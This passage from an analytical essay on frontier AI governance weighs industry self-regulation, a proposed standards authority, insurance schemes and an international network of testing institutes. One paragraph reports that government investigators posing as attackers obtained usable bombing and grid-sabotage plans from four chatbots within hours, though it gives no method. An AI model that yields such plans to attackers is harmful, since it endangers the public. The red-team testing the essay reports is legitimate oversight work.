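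The companies have separately accepted one outside check, an external audit. On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The planned authority could make the accord more useful by telling the auditors what to check.

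### The case for self-regulation

Developers know more about frontier models than anyone else, and they have the money and computing power to test them. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to attract good technical staff, and CAISI's budget is evidence for this. A private body can also start without waiting for Congress and revise a test in weeks.

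Gadinis adds a political reason. He argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A government regulator could therefore be lenient with a company the president liked and pursue one he disliked. This gives developers that say they want rules some reason to fear the regulator.

His preferred model is accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their positions at firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More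 than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

This is good evidence that a private body can write standards that governments trust. It is weaker evidence for the three companies' planned authority, which looks more like the club founded in 1973 than the board that replaced it in 2001. That reform took 28 years and came only after a powerful regulator withheld recognition. The companies could avoid much of this delay by making the authority independent of them from the start, paying for several years of its work in advance and giving up any say over who runs it.

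### The critics' case

Critics point out that the industry has promised to police itself many times. Kornbluh argues that its promises, from the Seoul summit to the White House accord, have failed. She cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators posed as attackers. They needed less than 12 hours with each of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to get usable plans for bombing a target and for sabotaging the electricity grid. Each of the planned authority's three founders makes one of these chatbots, and all three had safety frameworks at the time.

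These failures make it harder to argue that good intentions are enough. They do not prove that a common standard would fail too, because each company had been working to its own. But a common standard would have helped only if somebody had made the companies fix what the investigators found.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who will write them. His company later signed the Paris Declaration, so he evidently accepts common standards from a process that includes governments. A cartel is a real danger because the authority would decide which models count as frontier models,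 and its founders could set testing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford.

Kornbluh would put duties in law and leave the technical detail to government experts. She cites a bill that follows the main lesson of the Gujarat experiment by having the government assign independent testers to check models before release or broad internal use. Another proposal would give NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the protections each level requires. She also wants default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, which would have helped the EU when its standards were late.

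Insurance could give a private body some power to enforce standards without a new regulator. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Because every member would help pay for the others' accidents, each would have a reason to insist that the others take care. This is a better incentive than goodwill, but it weakens for the worst risks, because no pool of premiums could pay for a pandemic. A developer that thought the rules too strict could also stay out unless a law required it to buy insurance.

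The plan's critics are right about enforcement, though government has been slow, as its supporters say. An authority that published a good test and a common form for incident reports would be better for everyone than the current mix of company frameworks, even if it never punished anyone. But legislators might treat the authority as a reason to do nothing. The White House accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law, and Congress would do well to set a date for that.

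### One institution or a network

The signatories of the Call for Control asked governments to consider a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports their requests for testing and common standards but doubts the idea of a new institution. He thinks the main problem is that too few institutions can understand and challenge frontier models independently, so governments depend on companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. A new global body would not by itself create that expertise in Nairobi or New Delhi.

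Komaitis bases his alternative on the internet, where separate organisations handle technical standards, addresses and names, and none runs the whole. His best example is the handling of security incidents. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was confused. An emergency centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries and companies built their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum connected them. Under his proposal, AI institutes would similarly share methods and incident reports, use common standards, and earn controlled access to models through accreditation.

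A network has advantages for testing. Local institutes can find problems in languages and public services that a distant laboratory would miss, and the network can survive if one government loses interest or changes its institute's instructions. The recent history of the American centre shows that such changes do happen.

The internet is a less convincing guide to how the institutes would get developers to cooperate. Companies needed common protocols to connect to one another, as Roberts and Ziosi pointed out, but a developer can refuse an institute access and still sell its model. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and that difference favours a central body. One institution could plausibly deal with the handful of frontier developers, and giving thirty institutes access to the same unreleased model would create more opportunities to steal it.

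The best reply to Komaitis comes from Gadinis, who had argued for a single independent standards board a month earlier. Accounting has many auditors in many countries, but they check companies against a written standard. Without one, they may all do careful work and still produce results that nobody can compare. Komaitis also wants common standards, but he leaves open who would decide their content when the institutes disagree.

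Suppose London's institute finds that a model gives beginners too much help with a biological weapon, and CAISSI finds that it is safely below the limit. The difference might come from which beginners the institutes recruited, how much time they allowed or how hard they tried to get past the model's protections. A network can circulate both reports, but the developer will quote the more favourable one. A small central board could say which method the standard requires and ask an institute in another country to repeat the test. It would need a few dozen staff and no laboratory of its own, and the institutes would keep most of the expertise that Komaitis wants to spread.
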